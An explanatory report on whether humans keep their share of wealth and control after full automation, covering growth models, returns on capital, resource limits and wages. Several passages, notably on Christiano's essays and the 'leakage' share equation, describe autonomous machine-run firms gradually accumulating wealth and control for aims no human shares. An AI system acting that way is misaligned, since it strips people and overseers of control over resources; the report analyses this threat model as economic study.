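# Whether humans keep their share of resources and influence as machine economies meet physical limits

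## What it means for humans to control a share of resources

Full automation means that machines can do every task in production. No economy has reached it, so everything written about it rests on growth theory, arithmetic, historical comparison or invented scenarios. In most of these accounts, wages shrink to a small share of income, and people live mainly off what they own: firms, machines, land and mineral rights. When machines took over the last of the work, humans would own nearly all of these things. The question is whether humans could own only a small share of them a hundred years later, even without theft or war.

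The landed aristocracy is a rough historical precedent, though people disagree about what it shows. *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, compares humans' position to that of the aristocrats, who entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of the political system. Within one or two centuries they were a minor force, in many countries without violence. Some readers replied that the heirs of those families are still very rich. Both can be true, because a family can keep its fortune while its share shrinks in an economy that grows many times larger.

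Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) describe the same outcome for humans as a whole in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*. They sketch a "dual human–TAI economy", in which transformative AI (TAI) is software that lets unaided machines do every economically valuable task better than people. The machines respect human property but accumulate their own capital, and the fraction of physical capital they own tends to one. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka expect this result but do not derive it from anyone's saving, because they deliberately leave preferences open. They also assume that the human sector runs on human minds, helped at most by AI tools. People who owned part of the machine sector would presumably grow richer along with it, so the result depends on who owns what and how fast each side adds to its capital.

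### The economic terms

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a 2025 essay written with Dwarkesh Patel, the economist Trammell uses "capital" to mean everything productive besides labour, such as a barber's chair and scissors or the equipment in a factory. That definition is broad enough to include land, but this report needs to separate capital that can be reproduced from resources that are fixed. Reproducible capital means productive things that people or machines can make more of, such as factories, robots and computers. Fixed resources are inputs such as land, sunlight and minerals, whose supply investment can't increase, or can increase only slowly. Resource rent is what a user pays the owner of a fixed resource. Trammell puts natural resources' share of world income at around 5%, or much more if one counts urban land, which is valuable mostly because other people are nearby. Below, wealth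 means reproducible capital and fixed resources together.

The return on capital, written r, is the yearly income from a unit of capital, minus the value it loses to wear and obsolescence, as a fraction of its value. A robot worth $100,000 that brings in $20,000 and loses $12,000 in value over a year has a return of 8%. An old rule of thumb was that capital loses 5 to 10% of its value a year, but Trammell cites an estimate of 30% for graphics processors, the chips that run most AI. Such a chip has to earn 30% of its value each year to break even.

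The labour share is the fraction of total income paid as wages. The International Labour Organization's series, as described in Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)* (2026), also counts employers' social contributions and the part of self-employed people's income that rewards their work. Most of what remains goes to owners of capital, whose share in the developed world has historically moved between 20 and 40%. On the standard view, it stayed in that range because production needs both labour and capital, so a third hammer adds little for a worker with two hands. Full automation would remove this limit by making labour and capital gross substitutes, which means that when one becomes more plentiful relative to the other, its share of income rises.

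Full automation in Trammell's sense requires only that every good or service, or a close substitute for it, be technically possible to automate, and that capital be abundant. Some people might still hold jobs, perhaps well-paid ones.

They might even hold enough of them to keep the labour share up, which would take much of the force out of the ownership question. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), by the same economist, has a neat illustration of how. Some goods are "human-intrinsic", such as a concert, where part of the point is that people perform it. Suppose a consumer's satisfaction is

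u = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L),

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human performance. Machines can supply up to ten units of satisfaction and people at most one, so this consumer hardly dotes on human work. Yet with L fixed at 1, spending on people is about 9% of the total when K is 1 and about 99% when K is 10, because one more machine-made thing has become nearly worthless.

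Trammell nonetheless doubts that labour will hold its share. Natural beaches and historical artefacts will also stay scarce, so they could compete with human work for spending. Arms and lawsuits can absorb almost any amount of capital, because the aim is to outdo a rival. And a concert takes up an evening that people could spend on much better machine-made entertainment. Trammell acknowledges that these arguments are not a proof. But if labour kept its share only through a few star performers, nearly everyone else would still depend on ownership.

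### Living standards, ownership and control

A person's standard of living depends on how much she can consume. It can rise while her share of the total falls, and something like this has already happened to wage earners in a mild form. UN News' *Tech progress, automation, AI, cut workers' share of wealth* (2024) reports that output per hour rose by 58% between 2004 and 2024, while labour income rose by 53%. Workers earned more in 2024 than in 2004, but received a smaller share of what the economy produced.

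*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an extreme case of the same divergence between pay and share. In the model, once computers can do all the work that growth depends on, nobody will pay a worker more than the cost of the computing power that could replace her. Average wages still end up higher than before the machines came. But computing power keeps growing and human skill does not, so labour's share of income tends to zero. That share is at most the computing power needed to replace all human work, divided by the sum of that amount and all machine computing power. With ten billion people at 10^18 operations a second each, and a speculative long-run limit of 10^54 for the machines, the bound is about one part in 10^26. The bound falls that low only if computing power comes close to the limit. Pay and share would diverge with far less computing power, provided machines keep multiplying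 after wages have stopped rising.

If the labour share fell to zero, humans could still own all wealth, including the machines, or none of it. Discussions of automation often treat a zero labour share as if it meant that humans own nothing. Growiec and colleagues observe that it makes no difference to a country's domestic accounts whether foreigners or autonomous machines collect the gains. The citizens of a small country could live better each decade while outsiders buy up its firms.

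People can own resources without controlling them. A company could have only human shareholders, but machine managers that reinvest all its profit as they see fit. If the shareholders never vote and could not understand the accounts, they legally own the company's wealth, but no human decides how it is used. By contrast, when a machine runs a fund on the instructions of a person who understands them and can change them, that person is still in control. In *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation*, Paul Christiano (2014) similarly says that certain values control resources when those resources are used in the service of those values, whoever legally owns them.

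The human share, h, is the fraction of all wealth that is used as humans decide. It can fall without any change in legal title, and even while everyone alive grows richer.

### Christiano's two positions

Christiano, an AI researcher, wrote two essays in 2014 that support opposite conclusions about what happens to h. Both are informal arguments that use no data from an automated economy.

Christiano's May essay on capital accumulation begins with a model he calls naive and, for the present world, untenable. In the model, whoever controls resources today controls what those resources produce tomorrow. If everyone reinvests everything, an owner of 1% of the world still has 1% in the far future, while anyone who reinvests less falls behind. Real fortunes do not behave like this, and Christiano thinks this is mostly because people are the most important resource and nobody can own the next generation.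 Children do not reliably share their parents' values. An owner of 1% of all capital collects only about 0.3% of world product, because most of that product goes to wages. Governments also tax her, and the managers who take over when she dies want slightly different things.

Machine intelligence could undo each of these. Christiano thought an owner could "probably, eventually" choose the values of her machines. If she owned 1% of the machines, she would also collect 1% of what machine workers earn. Machines with political representation might resist redistribution that reduced the influence of their owners' values, and a machine manager could carry out an owner's wishes indefinitely. The arrival of machine intelligence might then bring about a "crystallization of influence", in which the distribution of resources at that moment lasts for a very long time. Christiano thought this plausible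 though far from certain. He also warned that influence might shift during the transition, perhaps largely to machines with alien values.

In August of the same year, Christiano's *Three impacts of machine intelligence* took that warning further. He wrote that it would be surprising today to find PepsiCo controlling 30% of the world's resources and using them for a corporate mission that no human cared about, because PepsiCo consists of humans who are legally bound to serve other humans. A firm managed by machines would lack that tie to people, and autonomous firms might come to hold much of the world's wealth for purposes that no human shares. He still hoped that people would remain fairly rich in absolute terms. The other two impacts in the title are faster growth and lower wages. He considered this one the most speculative of the three, and the one that regulation or other coordination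 was most likely to prevent.

The essays disagree mostly about the machines' aims. If owners can set those aims and keep them from changing, machines are unusually reliable property and h may hardly change. If owners can't, or don't bother to, humans can lose control of wealth without any change in recorded ownership.

### The share equation

The equation below makes these positions comparable. It is simple bookkeeping written for this report, not taken from a published model, and it cannot predict anything without values for the rates.

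Call the wealth that humans control H and the wealth that machines control M, so that h = H/(H + M). Human wealth grows at a net rate a, which is everything it earns, plus anything people save out of wages, minus what they spend, all as a fraction of H. Machine-controlled wealth grows at a net rate b, reckoned the same way. Each year a fraction λ of human wealth, the leakage, passes to machine control. Then

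dH/dt = aH − λH

dM/dt = bM + λH.

Leakage drops out of the sum, because one side gains what the other loses, and total wealth grows at the rate ha + (1 − h)b. The growth rate of the human share is the growth rate of H minus the growth rate of the total, which comes to (1 − h)(a − b) − λ. Multiplying by h gives

dh/dt = h(1 − h)(a − b) − λh.

Suppose humans start with 90% of all wealth, nothing leaks, and human wealth grows two percentage points a year more slowly than machine wealth, so that a − b = −0.02. Human wealth is then nine times machine wealth at the start, and the ratio shrinks by 2% a year. The human share, h, falls to half after ln 9 / 0.02, or about 110, years and to 10% after another 110. The decline is easy to miss at first because h falls by only 0.18 of a percentage point in the first year. By the time human and machine wealth are equal, it is falling by half a point a year.

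If human wealth had grown at 3% a year in this example and machine wealth at 5%, humans would be about 27 times as wealthy by the time their share fell to half as they were at the start. For that share to fall from 99% to 10% within a century, machine wealth would have to grow about 6.8 percentage points a year faster than human wealth.

Only the difference between a and b enters the equation, so a return that both sides earn cancels out. Suppose each side earns r, and each year humans spend a fraction c of their wealth and machines a fraction m. Then a = r − c and b = r − m, so a − b = m − c. If the return falls from 10% to 3% while c and m stay the same, the path of h does not change. Christiano makes the same point about losses. If the world grows by 2% a year and chance destroys 1% of everything, net growth is 1% and nobody's share changes.

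So if limits on land and energy lower the return, this can change the human share only indirectly, through saving, resource ownership or leakage. If humans save half their income and machines save all of theirs, machine wealth grows faster than human wealth by half of r, which is 5 points at a return of 10% and 1.5 points at a return of 3%. A lower return would then slow the decline in the human share. If humans hold the land and machines hold the robots, a shift of income from robots to land raises a relative to b. Low returns could also change leakage by pushing owners to hand over more decisions, or fewer.

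Leakage can also give machines their first wealth, which unequal growth cannot. When h is one, the term h(1 − h)(a − b) is zero because machines have nothing to compound. Leakage also lowers the human share faster than unequal growth does while that share is high. At h = 90%, a leakage of 2% a year takes 1.8 points in the first year, ten times as much as the two-point growth gap. If human wealth grows faster than machine wealth by more than the leakage rate (a − b > λ), the human share settles at 1 − λ/(a − b). With a two-point advantage and a leakage of half a percent a year, that is 75%.

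## The return on capital once machines can do all work

If humans reinvest half of their returns on wealth and machines reinvest all of theirs, with no leakage and no wages, the human share of wealth falls from 90% to 50% in about 146 years at a 3% return and about 44 years at 10%. Growth theory gives reasons to expect a much higher return after full automation than today, though some economists doubt it would last.

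### Why the return falls today

People can add machines much faster than they can add workers, so as capital accumulates, each new machine has fewer hands to run it. Economists often describe this with the production function

Y = (φK^ρ + (1 − φ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and φ is a weight between zero and one. The number ρ, which is at most one, measures how well machines can replace workers. The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), is the percentage by which firms raise capital per worker when wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of renting capital. Labour and capital are complements if this elasticity is below one, and gross substitutes if it is above one.

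One more unit of capital adds φ(Y/K)^(1 − ρ) to output. The table gives this gross return, before wear and obsolescence, for an invented economy with φ = 1/2 and one worker. Capital's share of income is in brackets.

| Capital per worker | Elasticity 1/2 | Elasticity 2 | Perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 (50%) | 0.50 (50%) | 0.50 (50%) |
| 10 | 0.017 (9%) | 0.33 (76%) | 0.50 (91%) |
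| 100 | 0.0002 (1%) | 0.28 (91%) | 0.50 (99%) |

When labour and capital are complements, a hundredfold increase in capital makes the return on it collapse. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 2, the same increase cuts the return by less than half, and the return never drops below 0.25 however much capital there is.

Today's economies are closest to the case in the left-hand column. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of growth models, cites evidence that the elasticity is no greater than one. The return on capital has held up anyway because technology has made workers in the developed world about 2% more productive each year, which has the same effect on capital as adding workers.

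### What changes when machines replace workers

If machines can do everything workers do, investors can double the workforce along with the factories, and output doubles too. In the limiting case, where human labour is a negligible part of the total, the production function becomes

Y = AK.

Here A is the yearly output of one unit of capital, which Trammell and Korinek describe as the number of machines that a machine can build in a year. The return is r = A − δ, where δ is the fraction of its value that capital loses each year. A machine that builds half a machine a year and loses a tenth of its value has a return of 40%, however many such machines there are. If owners reinvest a fraction s of output, the capital stock grows at sA − δ, which in this example is 15% a year when they reinvest half.

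The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* traces two prominent forecasts of explosive growth to the AK model, which is older than the debate about AI. The model sets the exponent on capital to one, which rules out diminishing returns, and its critics think this assumes what the forecasters want to show. Full automation gives a reason for that exponent, because labour was the input that investors couldn't multiply. But the reason holds only if no other input is scarce, and land and energy may be.

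### Growth and wages in the models

Growth can also be very fast with diminishing returns, provided that machines keep getting cheaper. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a paper from 2001, worked out such a case. Output is

Y = T L^α K^β M^γ,

where T is the general level of technology, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. Labour, L, is the sum of human workers and machines intelligent enough to replace them. Hanson sets the exponents at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.02, so doubling all the inputs raises output by only about 70%. The price of computers, though, halves every two years.

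An investor will buy a computer only if its yearly earnings cover the interest on its price and the fall in that price. At first, machines able to replace people cost too much to be worth buying, and wages rise with output. Once they are worth buying, no worker can earn more than the machine that would replace her, so wages fall as fast as computer prices. The world economy's growth rate rises from 4.3% to 45% a year, so output doubles every 18 months.

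Hanson assumes that the interest rate stays constant during steady growth and doesn't work out its level. He mentions logarithmic utility as one case that would justify this assumption. In that case, the interest rate equals the growth rate plus the rate at which people discount the future, so it would be above 45%.

People could still grow rich in this economy if they kept a constant fraction of the capital. Hanson assumes that this fraction stays constant, so his model can't show whether the human share would last. Wages would recover if owners wanted some services that only humans can provide. If such services kept labour's exponent at 0.05, wages would rise with output, and the economy would double every 27 months.

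The growth figures are sensitive to small changes in the model. In one variation, technology improves with production experience, and Hanson moves less than 0.01 from labour's exponent to the machines'. The doubling time then drops from 16 years to 13 months. With a slightly larger change, the model has no steady growth rate.

Whether wages fall depends on the details of the model, and Trammell and Korinek compare many. If machines are good but imperfect substitutes for workers, wages rise quickly because a huge stock of capital makes each worker more useful. In the table's middle column, the wage grows 5.5-fold as capital per worker goes from 1 to 100, while the labour share falls from 50% to 9%. If machines are perfect substitutes, adding more of them does not change the wage.

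Better robots can lower wages by drawing capital away from workers. Trammell and Korinek model an economy in which one sector uses only robots and another uses workers and equipment. When robots improve, investors move money from equipment into robots until capital earns the same return in both sectors. If a third of the second sector's income goes to equipment, wages rise only if workers' productivity grows more than half as fast as robots' productivity.

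The labour share depends much less on the choice of model. It tends to zero in nearly every case where machines are gross substitutes for workers throughout production. Automating research alone would probably leave labour with a positive share, since production would still need people. Trammell and Korinek also argue that if a machine that can do all work is possible at some fixed price, rising wages will eventually make it worth buying, so full automation doesn't require a sudden fall in cost.

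Trammell and Korinek report in the 2025 revision of their review that capital and labour are still complements in actual economies and that growth is not speeding up.

### How fast machines could build more machines

The models don't specify how large A would be. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of essays from 2026, estimates it from how American industry produces things now, assuming full automation but no other improvement in technology.

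The calculation starts from official tables of what each of 398 industries buys from the others, and adds the buildings and equipment that each industry needs and how fast they wear out. It then looks for the mix of industries that could grow fastest if the economy reinvested all its output. In that mix, every industry grows at the same rate g, and

x = Ux + Dx + gSx.

The list x gives the output of each industry. The table U gives the materials used up per dollar of output, D the replacement of worn-out capital, and S the stock of capital required. The von Neumann growth rate is the value of g that solves this equation with every output positive.

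Robots and computers replace workers. A robot body costs $30,000 and can work nearly all 8,760 hours of the year. Paying people $30 an hour for the same hours would cost about $260,000. A server costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and replaces the thinking of more than a hundred workers. Each row below adds an assumption to those above it. The rates are per year with continuous compounding, so a rate of 0.69 means doubling every year.

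| Assumption added | Plants run as now | Staffed day and night | No downtime at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing cost money | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Mining and energy need more capital | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Building and delivery take time | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| People consume part of output | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Making robots and computing ten times as expensive slows growth, but the economy still doubles in about two years if plants run as they do now and no other costs are added.

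Today's economy could not grow at these rates immediately because it produces the wrong mix of things. Machinery would have to rise from 1.1% of output to 17%, and construction from under 5% to almost 20%. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that the whole economy would take about five years to double if 13% of GDP went into the self-reproducing sector, and about twelve years if only 0.1% did. Starting with the smaller share adds only about seven years because a sector that doubles every year or so soon outgrows the rest.

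When owners reinvest everything, capital grows at the rate of return it earns, so the fourth row is also an estimate of r. At the middle figure, 0.59, the human share would fall from 90% to 50% in about seven and a half years if humans reinvested half their income and machines reinvested all of theirs.

That figure is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, at least for present technology. The calculation applies today's production methods to an economy with a very different mix of industries, and an average over a whole industry can miss a narrow bottleneck, such as the most advanced chip factories. It also assumes robots that can do any physical job. *The AI Industrial Explosion* presents its result as in line with Hanson's, but the agreement is weak support, because Hanson's growth comes from falling computer prices and this calculation holds technology fixed. Better technology could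 raise the rate.

### Whether the return could stay high

The economist Brian Albrecht objects that even a very high return might not last in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), an Economic Forces essay replying to Trammell and Patel. He grants that easier substitution of capital for labor would raise capital's share of income, perhaps to 70 or 80%. But for the share to approach 100% while workers are still worth something, capital must grow without limit. That requires the return to exceed what savers demand, however much capital has accumulated. If the return ever drops below what they demand, accumulation stops.

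Albrecht puts savers' impatience at 3 to 5% a year and adds depreciation to get the gross return investors need. Rapid progress makes machines obsolete, so AI hardware might lose 30% of its value each year, and investors would then need a gross return of about 33%. The progress that lets machines replace workers would thus also raise the return needed to justify investing in them.

The obsolescence part of this argument seems weaker than the rest. The rates in *The AI Industrial Explosion* are already net of ordinary depreciation, and data centres make up only 0.5% of output in its fastest-growing economy. Subtracting another 30 percentage points from the middle estimate of 59% would still leave 29%, far above 5%. Machines also become obsolete because better or cheaper ones replace them, so the next dollar of investment buys more. In Hanson's model, computers lose about 29% of their value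 every year, and growth still reaches 45%.

Albrecht's requirement that the return on capital stay high forever is harder to meet. A calculation based on present industry is weak evidence about an economy a million times larger, and Albrecht mentions land as one possible source of diminishing returns. But if capital's share stopped at 80%, most income would still go to whoever controlled the capital.

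Capital's share could also stop rising if the rent on each machine fell as fast as the number of machines grew. Trammell and Korinek describe a case in which machines build more machines unaided, but making consumer goods takes both machines and people, with an elasticity of substitution of exactly one. Each machine can still make as many copies of itself as before, but its rent, measured in consumer goods, keeps falling. Labour keeps a constant share while consumption grows rapidly. They set the case aside because it depends on that exact elasticity. If the elasticity were slightly higher, the labour share would fall to zero, and if it were lower, the shortage of people would hold consumption back.

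A shortage of physical things to work on might also limit the gains from cheap intelligence. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide the economy into an intelligence sector, whose tasks need no physical presence, and a physical sector. A car factory needs both controllers and machines, and smarter controllers can increase the output of the same machines only up to a point. If the two sectors' outputs entered the production function at the start of this section with an elasticity of 1/2, and both outputs started at 1, unlimited intelligence would only double total output.

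In Kording and Marinescu's baseline simulation, wages rise and then fall as AI takes over intelligence tasks and workers crowd into physical jobs. If the stock of AI doubles every six months, wages keep rising throughout the takeover and level off some time after it is complete. Kording and Marinescu take the elasticity between the sectors from estimates for labour and capital in manufacturing, so the simulations illustrate a mechanism but don't measure it.

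Saturation is a good reason to expect a slower start, since software improves faster than robots. The argument is weaker after full automation, when machines can also enlarge the physical sector. *The AI Industrial Explosion* also treats computing as a small part of the problem. In its account, growth depends on how quickly an economy can produce steel, buildings and machine tools.

### Whether wages could hold up the human share

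Restrepo's model, in which wages end up positive but the labour share tends to zero, applies the AK idea to computing power. Once machines do all the work that growth depends on, and leaving aside any work that only humans still do, output becomes

Y = A(Q + E),

where Q is the economy's computing power and E is the computing power it would take to replace all human workers. Another unit of computing adds A to output however large Q is. A worker earns A times the computing power that she saves.

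Restrepo argues that people would not keep any essential job to themselves, even one in which they have a comparative advantage. A job done only by a fixed number of people would hold back an economy whose computing power kept growing, so the price of that work would rise until machines took it on. Other work, such as hospitality or crafts, could remain entirely human because growth doesn't depend on it, but its wages could not exceed the cost of automating it either.

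Average wages don't fall in Restrepo's model. A few workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so in an efficient market they must earn at least as much outside the zone as they would in it. The argument fails if the zone needs land or energy that machine-run firms will pay more for, though Restrepo expects AI to expand the supply of both.

Wages can raise the human share of wealth if people save part of them. Suppose that the saved wages come from outside the human sector and equal a fraction q of all wealth each year. Let a now leave out wages, and ignore leakage. The share equation becomes

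dh/dt = (1 − h)(q − h(b − a)).

If human wealth grows two percentage points a year more slowly than machine wealth and q is half a percent, the human share settles at q/(b − a), or 25%. Without wages, it would fall to zero. But q holds steady only if wages grow as fast as total wealth. In Restrepo's model, wages level off while computing power keeps growing, so q and the human share both tend to zero.

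A taste for things made by humans might stop wages from levelling off, but sales of these things bring new wealth into the human sector only when the buyers are outside it. If a human buys a concert ticket from a human pianist, the money just moves from one human to another, and the pianist may save more or less of it than the listener would have. The purchase still has a small benefit if the listener would otherwise have bought something from a machine-run firm, because the money stays among humans until the pianist spends it.

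Forethought's essay on human-made goods is about the labour share and doesn't cover whether machines would buy those goods. Labour's share of consumer spending could stay high even if humans controlled only 1% of the wealth, provided machine-controlled firms reinvested everything they earned.

Trammell and Korinek cite Korinek's list of jobs for which demand might survive full automation, including childcare, sport, religious services and human oversight of AI. Machine-run firms have no obvious use for most of these. Oversight is the most likely exception, since a law could require such firms to pay for it, or paying for it could serve their own aims.

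Even human buyers might not keep spending a constant share of their income on human work. Trammell points out that in the United States, wages in the arts, entertainment and recreation come to less than 0.6% of GDP. He compares human work to the original Coca-Cola, whose share of American soda sales fell from over 50% in 1940 to under 20% today because other companies kept inventing new drinks, even though people still liked it. He also cites Hubmer (2023), who found that richer Americans spend a larger fraction of their budgets on labour-intensive goods, but that the labour share still fell as the country grew richer because firms kept finding new uses for capital.

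## How fixed supplies of land, energy and matter lower the return on capital

The return on capital in the AK model stays constant because investors can multiply every input that production needs. Suppose production also needs something nobody can make more of, such as land or sunlight. If investors double the number of factories, robots and computers, each factory has half as much of this resource, so output less than doubles. The newest factory adds less output than earlier ones did, so the return on capital falls. The owners of twice as many factories are also bidding for the same land, so resource rent rises.

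### Two cases with the same starting point

The production function from the last section can describe this economy if the fixed resource takes labour's place:

Y = A(0.95K^ρ + 0.05R^ρ)^(1/ρ).

In this invented economy, K is all reproducible capital, including the machines that do the work, R is the fixed resource and A is the level of technology. Human labour is too small a part of production to matter. K and R both start at 1, and R never changes. In a competitive market, owners earn on each unit what the last unit adds to output, so the resource begins with 5% of income and capital with 95%. All results below for this economy are calculated from these assumptions.

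When the elasticity of substitution between capital and the resource is exactly one, the formula takes what economists call the Cobb-Douglas form:

Y = A K^0.95 R^0.05.

The gross return on capital is then 0.95A(R/K)^0.05. Each doubling of capital lowers it by only 3.4%, so halving the return takes 20 doublings, or about a million-fold growth in capital. By then the rent on a unit of the resource is about 524,000 times what it was. Capital's income has grown by the same factor, so the resource's share of total income is still 5%.

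With an elasticity of one half, resources are harder to replace, and the formula becomes

Y = A/(0.95/K + 0.05/R).

The gross return is now 0.95A/(0.95 + 0.05K)², since R is 1. It falls to half its starting level when capital has grown about nine-fold. The resource's share of income is 0.05K/(0.95 + 0.05K), which passes one half when capital has grown 19-fold. Output can never exceed 20 times its starting level, however much capital grows.

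| Capital | Return, elasticity 1 | Resource share | Return, elasticity 1/2 | Resource share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 5% | 100% | 5% |
| 9.3 | 89% | 5% | 50% | 33% |
| 20 | 86% | 5% | 26% | 51% |
| 100 | 79% | 5% | 3% | 84% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 5% | about 0% | about 100% |

The table gives the gross return as a percentage of its starting level. If capital and the resource were gross substitutes, with an elasticity of 2, the return would never fall by more than 5% and the resource's share would tend to zero.

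The net return falls proportionally faster than the gross return, because machines wear out at the same rate whatever they earn. Suppose the gross return starts at 40% and capital loses 10% of its value a year. Halving the gross return to 20% cuts the net return from 30% to 10%. Suppose also that savers stop adding to their capital once the net return falls to 5%, the top of Albrecht's range for their impatience. Capital then stops growing at roughly 14 times its starting level if the elasticity is one half, and at about 330 million times that level in the Cobb-Douglas case.

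A million-fold increase is only 20 doublings, compared with just over three for a nine-fold increase. If capital doubled every two years, the return would halve after about 40 years in the Cobb-Douglas case and after six or seven years in the other. Halving would take longer in both cases, because growth slows as the return falls.

Better technology can also keep the return from falling. In the Cobb-Douglas case, if A rises by 1% a year, capital and output can both grow by 20% a year without lowering the return. Trammell and Korinek use this case to show how little a 5% land share might slow growth. Automation that raised capital's share from 33% to 95% would increase the long-run growth rate more than ten-fold. Without the land constraint, though, the same technical progress would make growth speed up indefinitely.

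When the elasticity is one half, the kind of progress matters more. If technology improves generally, output eventually grows only as fast as the technology improves. But if engineers doubled what people could do with each unit of the resource, for example with solar panels that captured twice as much energy from the same field, capital could grow twice as large before the return fell to any given level.

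### How replaceable resources are

Whether limits bind after three doublings or 20 therefore depends mostly on how well labour and capital can substitute for scarce resources. Eden and Kuruc (2024) estimate this from data on the past half-century in *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*. They study whether a larger population would make people poorer, which also depends on how easily such substitution can happen.

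They add up the income that owners receive from oil, gas, coal, minerals, timber, cropland and pasture. It comes to less than 5% of world income, about 3% in the calculation they rely on, and it has had no lasting trend since 1970. Over the same period, the world's population doubled, and capital grew faster still. The use of farmland, fresh water, timber, wild fish and fossil fuels grew more slowly than either. If s is the resource share, E the quantity of resources and G the combined quantity of labour and capital, the production function implies that

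change in ln(s/(1 − s)) = ρ × change in ln(E/G).

The share has not moved, so the left side is about zero. Since E/G has clearly fallen, ρ must be about zero and the elasticity about one, which is the Cobb-Douglas case.

This is decent evidence about an economy like today's but much weaker evidence about an automated one, because an elasticity slightly below one would be hard to see in such data. If the true figure were 0.8 and labour and capital had tripled relative to resources, the resource share would have risen from 3% to 3.9%, and swings in the price of oil could easily hide that. But in the invented economy above, an elasticity of 0.8 reduces the growth needed to halve the return from million-fold to 250-fold.

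Eden and Kuruc say they have little confidence in their calibration at much larger populations. For their purposes there is a wide margin for error, because if resources per unit of labour and capital fell by half, the elasticity would have to be about 0.2 or lower for the resource share to rise from 3% to 30%. In an automated economy, that ratio might fall a hundred-fold, and by the same formula any elasticity below about 0.64 would be enough to raise the share that much.

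The speed of growth could also matter. Eden and Kuruc cite work by Hassler and others on fossil fuels, which suggests that energy can be very hard to replace over short periods, but that its share of income stays flat over long ones because people develop technology that uses less of it. Fifty years of data reflect the effects of these inventions. An economy that doubled every year or two would have much less time to develop such technology, although machines might also invent faster than people do.

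The present share also leaves out resources that are still too plentiful to command a rent. Trammell and Korinek point out that people use energy at less than 1/5,000 of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. Rare-earth metals exist in low concentrations throughout the crust, so anyone with enough energy could keep mining and refining them. Trammell and Korinek think a hard limit is unlikely to bind in the foreseeable future. They use the Cobb-Douglas case because they think assuming no drag at all would be too optimistic.

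Trammell likewise expects the share to stay low, perhaps for a long time, but presumes that it will rise to 100% as machines fill the world with solar panels and factories. These expectations can't both hold if the elasticity is always one, since the share would then never change. He must be assuming that resources become harder to replace as the economy approaches the limits of technology. That seems reasonable both intuitively and economically, since engineers can economise on land and energy for a long time but probably can't make things out of nothing.

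### What scarcity does to wages

Trammell and Korinek credit Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz with the general result for resources that are hard to replace. If the elasticity of substitution between a fixed resource and other inputs is below one, the resource eventually limits output even when machines can do all the work, and its share of income approaches one. Workers then compete with machines for the shrinking share that remains.

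Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, work out what happens to wages along the way. They count chips and chip factories as reproducible, even though these may be scarce for years. Land, space, minerals and solar radiation are fixed, and in the very long run they think the scarce input may be matter itself, or equivalently energy. Once machines can do enough of the work, output in their model is

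Y = A(K + L)^α M^(1 − α),

where M is the fixed resource and 1 − α its share of income. One unit of capital does the same work as one unit of labour, so both earn the same:

w = αA(K + L)^(α − 1) M^(1 − α).

As capital (K) grows, its gross return and the wage both fall. People keep investing until the gross return just covers the wear on their machines and the return they require for delaying consumption. Capital then stops growing, and the wage stays at that low level.

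This can happen even while some tasks still need people. Korinek and Suh simulate an economy in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, so there are always some tasks that only people can do. Wages rise forever if there is no fixed resource, but with a resource share of 10%, they peak after about ten years, and after 25 years labour is no longer scarcer than capital. The fixed resource discourages investment, so there is too little capital to keep the remaining human tasks valuable.

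These results assume that technology doesn't improve in other ways. In a separate version of the model, machines also automate research, and wages soar along with output. Korinek and Suh expect fixed resources to hold back both production and research eventually, but they don't combine the two versions. Their economy also has a single representative household that owns everything, so the model can show what each input earns but not whether humans would still own the capital or the land.

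Wages might fall so far that nobody could live on them. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* gives the following argument. Let output be

Y = A L^a K^b W^c,

where W is land and the exponents add up to one. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the essay defines as technology able to replace people in all labour tasks, adds to L. If labour and capital both double while land stays the same, output less than doubles and the wage falls. Better technology can outweigh this for a while, as it has since the Industrial Revolution. It can't do so forever, because even 1% annual growth in productivity would multiply it by about 10^129 over 30,000 years.

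Before the Industrial Revolution, starvation put a floor under wages, since a wage too low to feed workers reduced their number, which pushed wages back up. That floor disappears if machines can do the same work, because a machine has to earn only enough to cover its energy and upkeep, which could cost less than feeding a person. Machines could also drive up the price of food by making it more profitable to use farmland for computing. Comparative advantage implies that people would still gain from trade, but they might not earn enough to eat.

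Epoch AI puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These are the author's guesses, not outputs of a model. The 20-year forecast depends less on a shortage of land than on a shortage of railways, factories and other capital that grows more slowly than AGI.

The effect on wages depends heavily on how easily machines can replace workers. Trammell and Korinek show that when land is Cobb-Douglas and all technical progress improves capital, wages still rise if ρ, now measured between machines and workers, is below the combined share of machines and workers in income. With a land share of 5%, wages rise as long as the elasticity between machines and workers is below 20, so they fall only if machines are almost perfect substitutes for workers. If land is harder to replace, with an elasticity below one, wages eventually fall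 if machines and workers are gross substitutes to any degree.

Workers could not count on retreating to Restrepo's AI-free zone either, because machine-run firms might outbid them for the land. Landowners could live well in such an economy without wages, but people who owned nothing would need transfers or charity.

### Who would own the scarce resource

Suppose humans own the whole fixed resource, spend their rent and never sell land, while machines control all the reproducible capital. The human share of gross income then equals the resource share. Each new factory makes land scarcer and raises the rent that machines pay to humans. With an elasticity of one half, the human share rises from 5% to 33% after nine-fold growth and 51% after twenty-fold growth.

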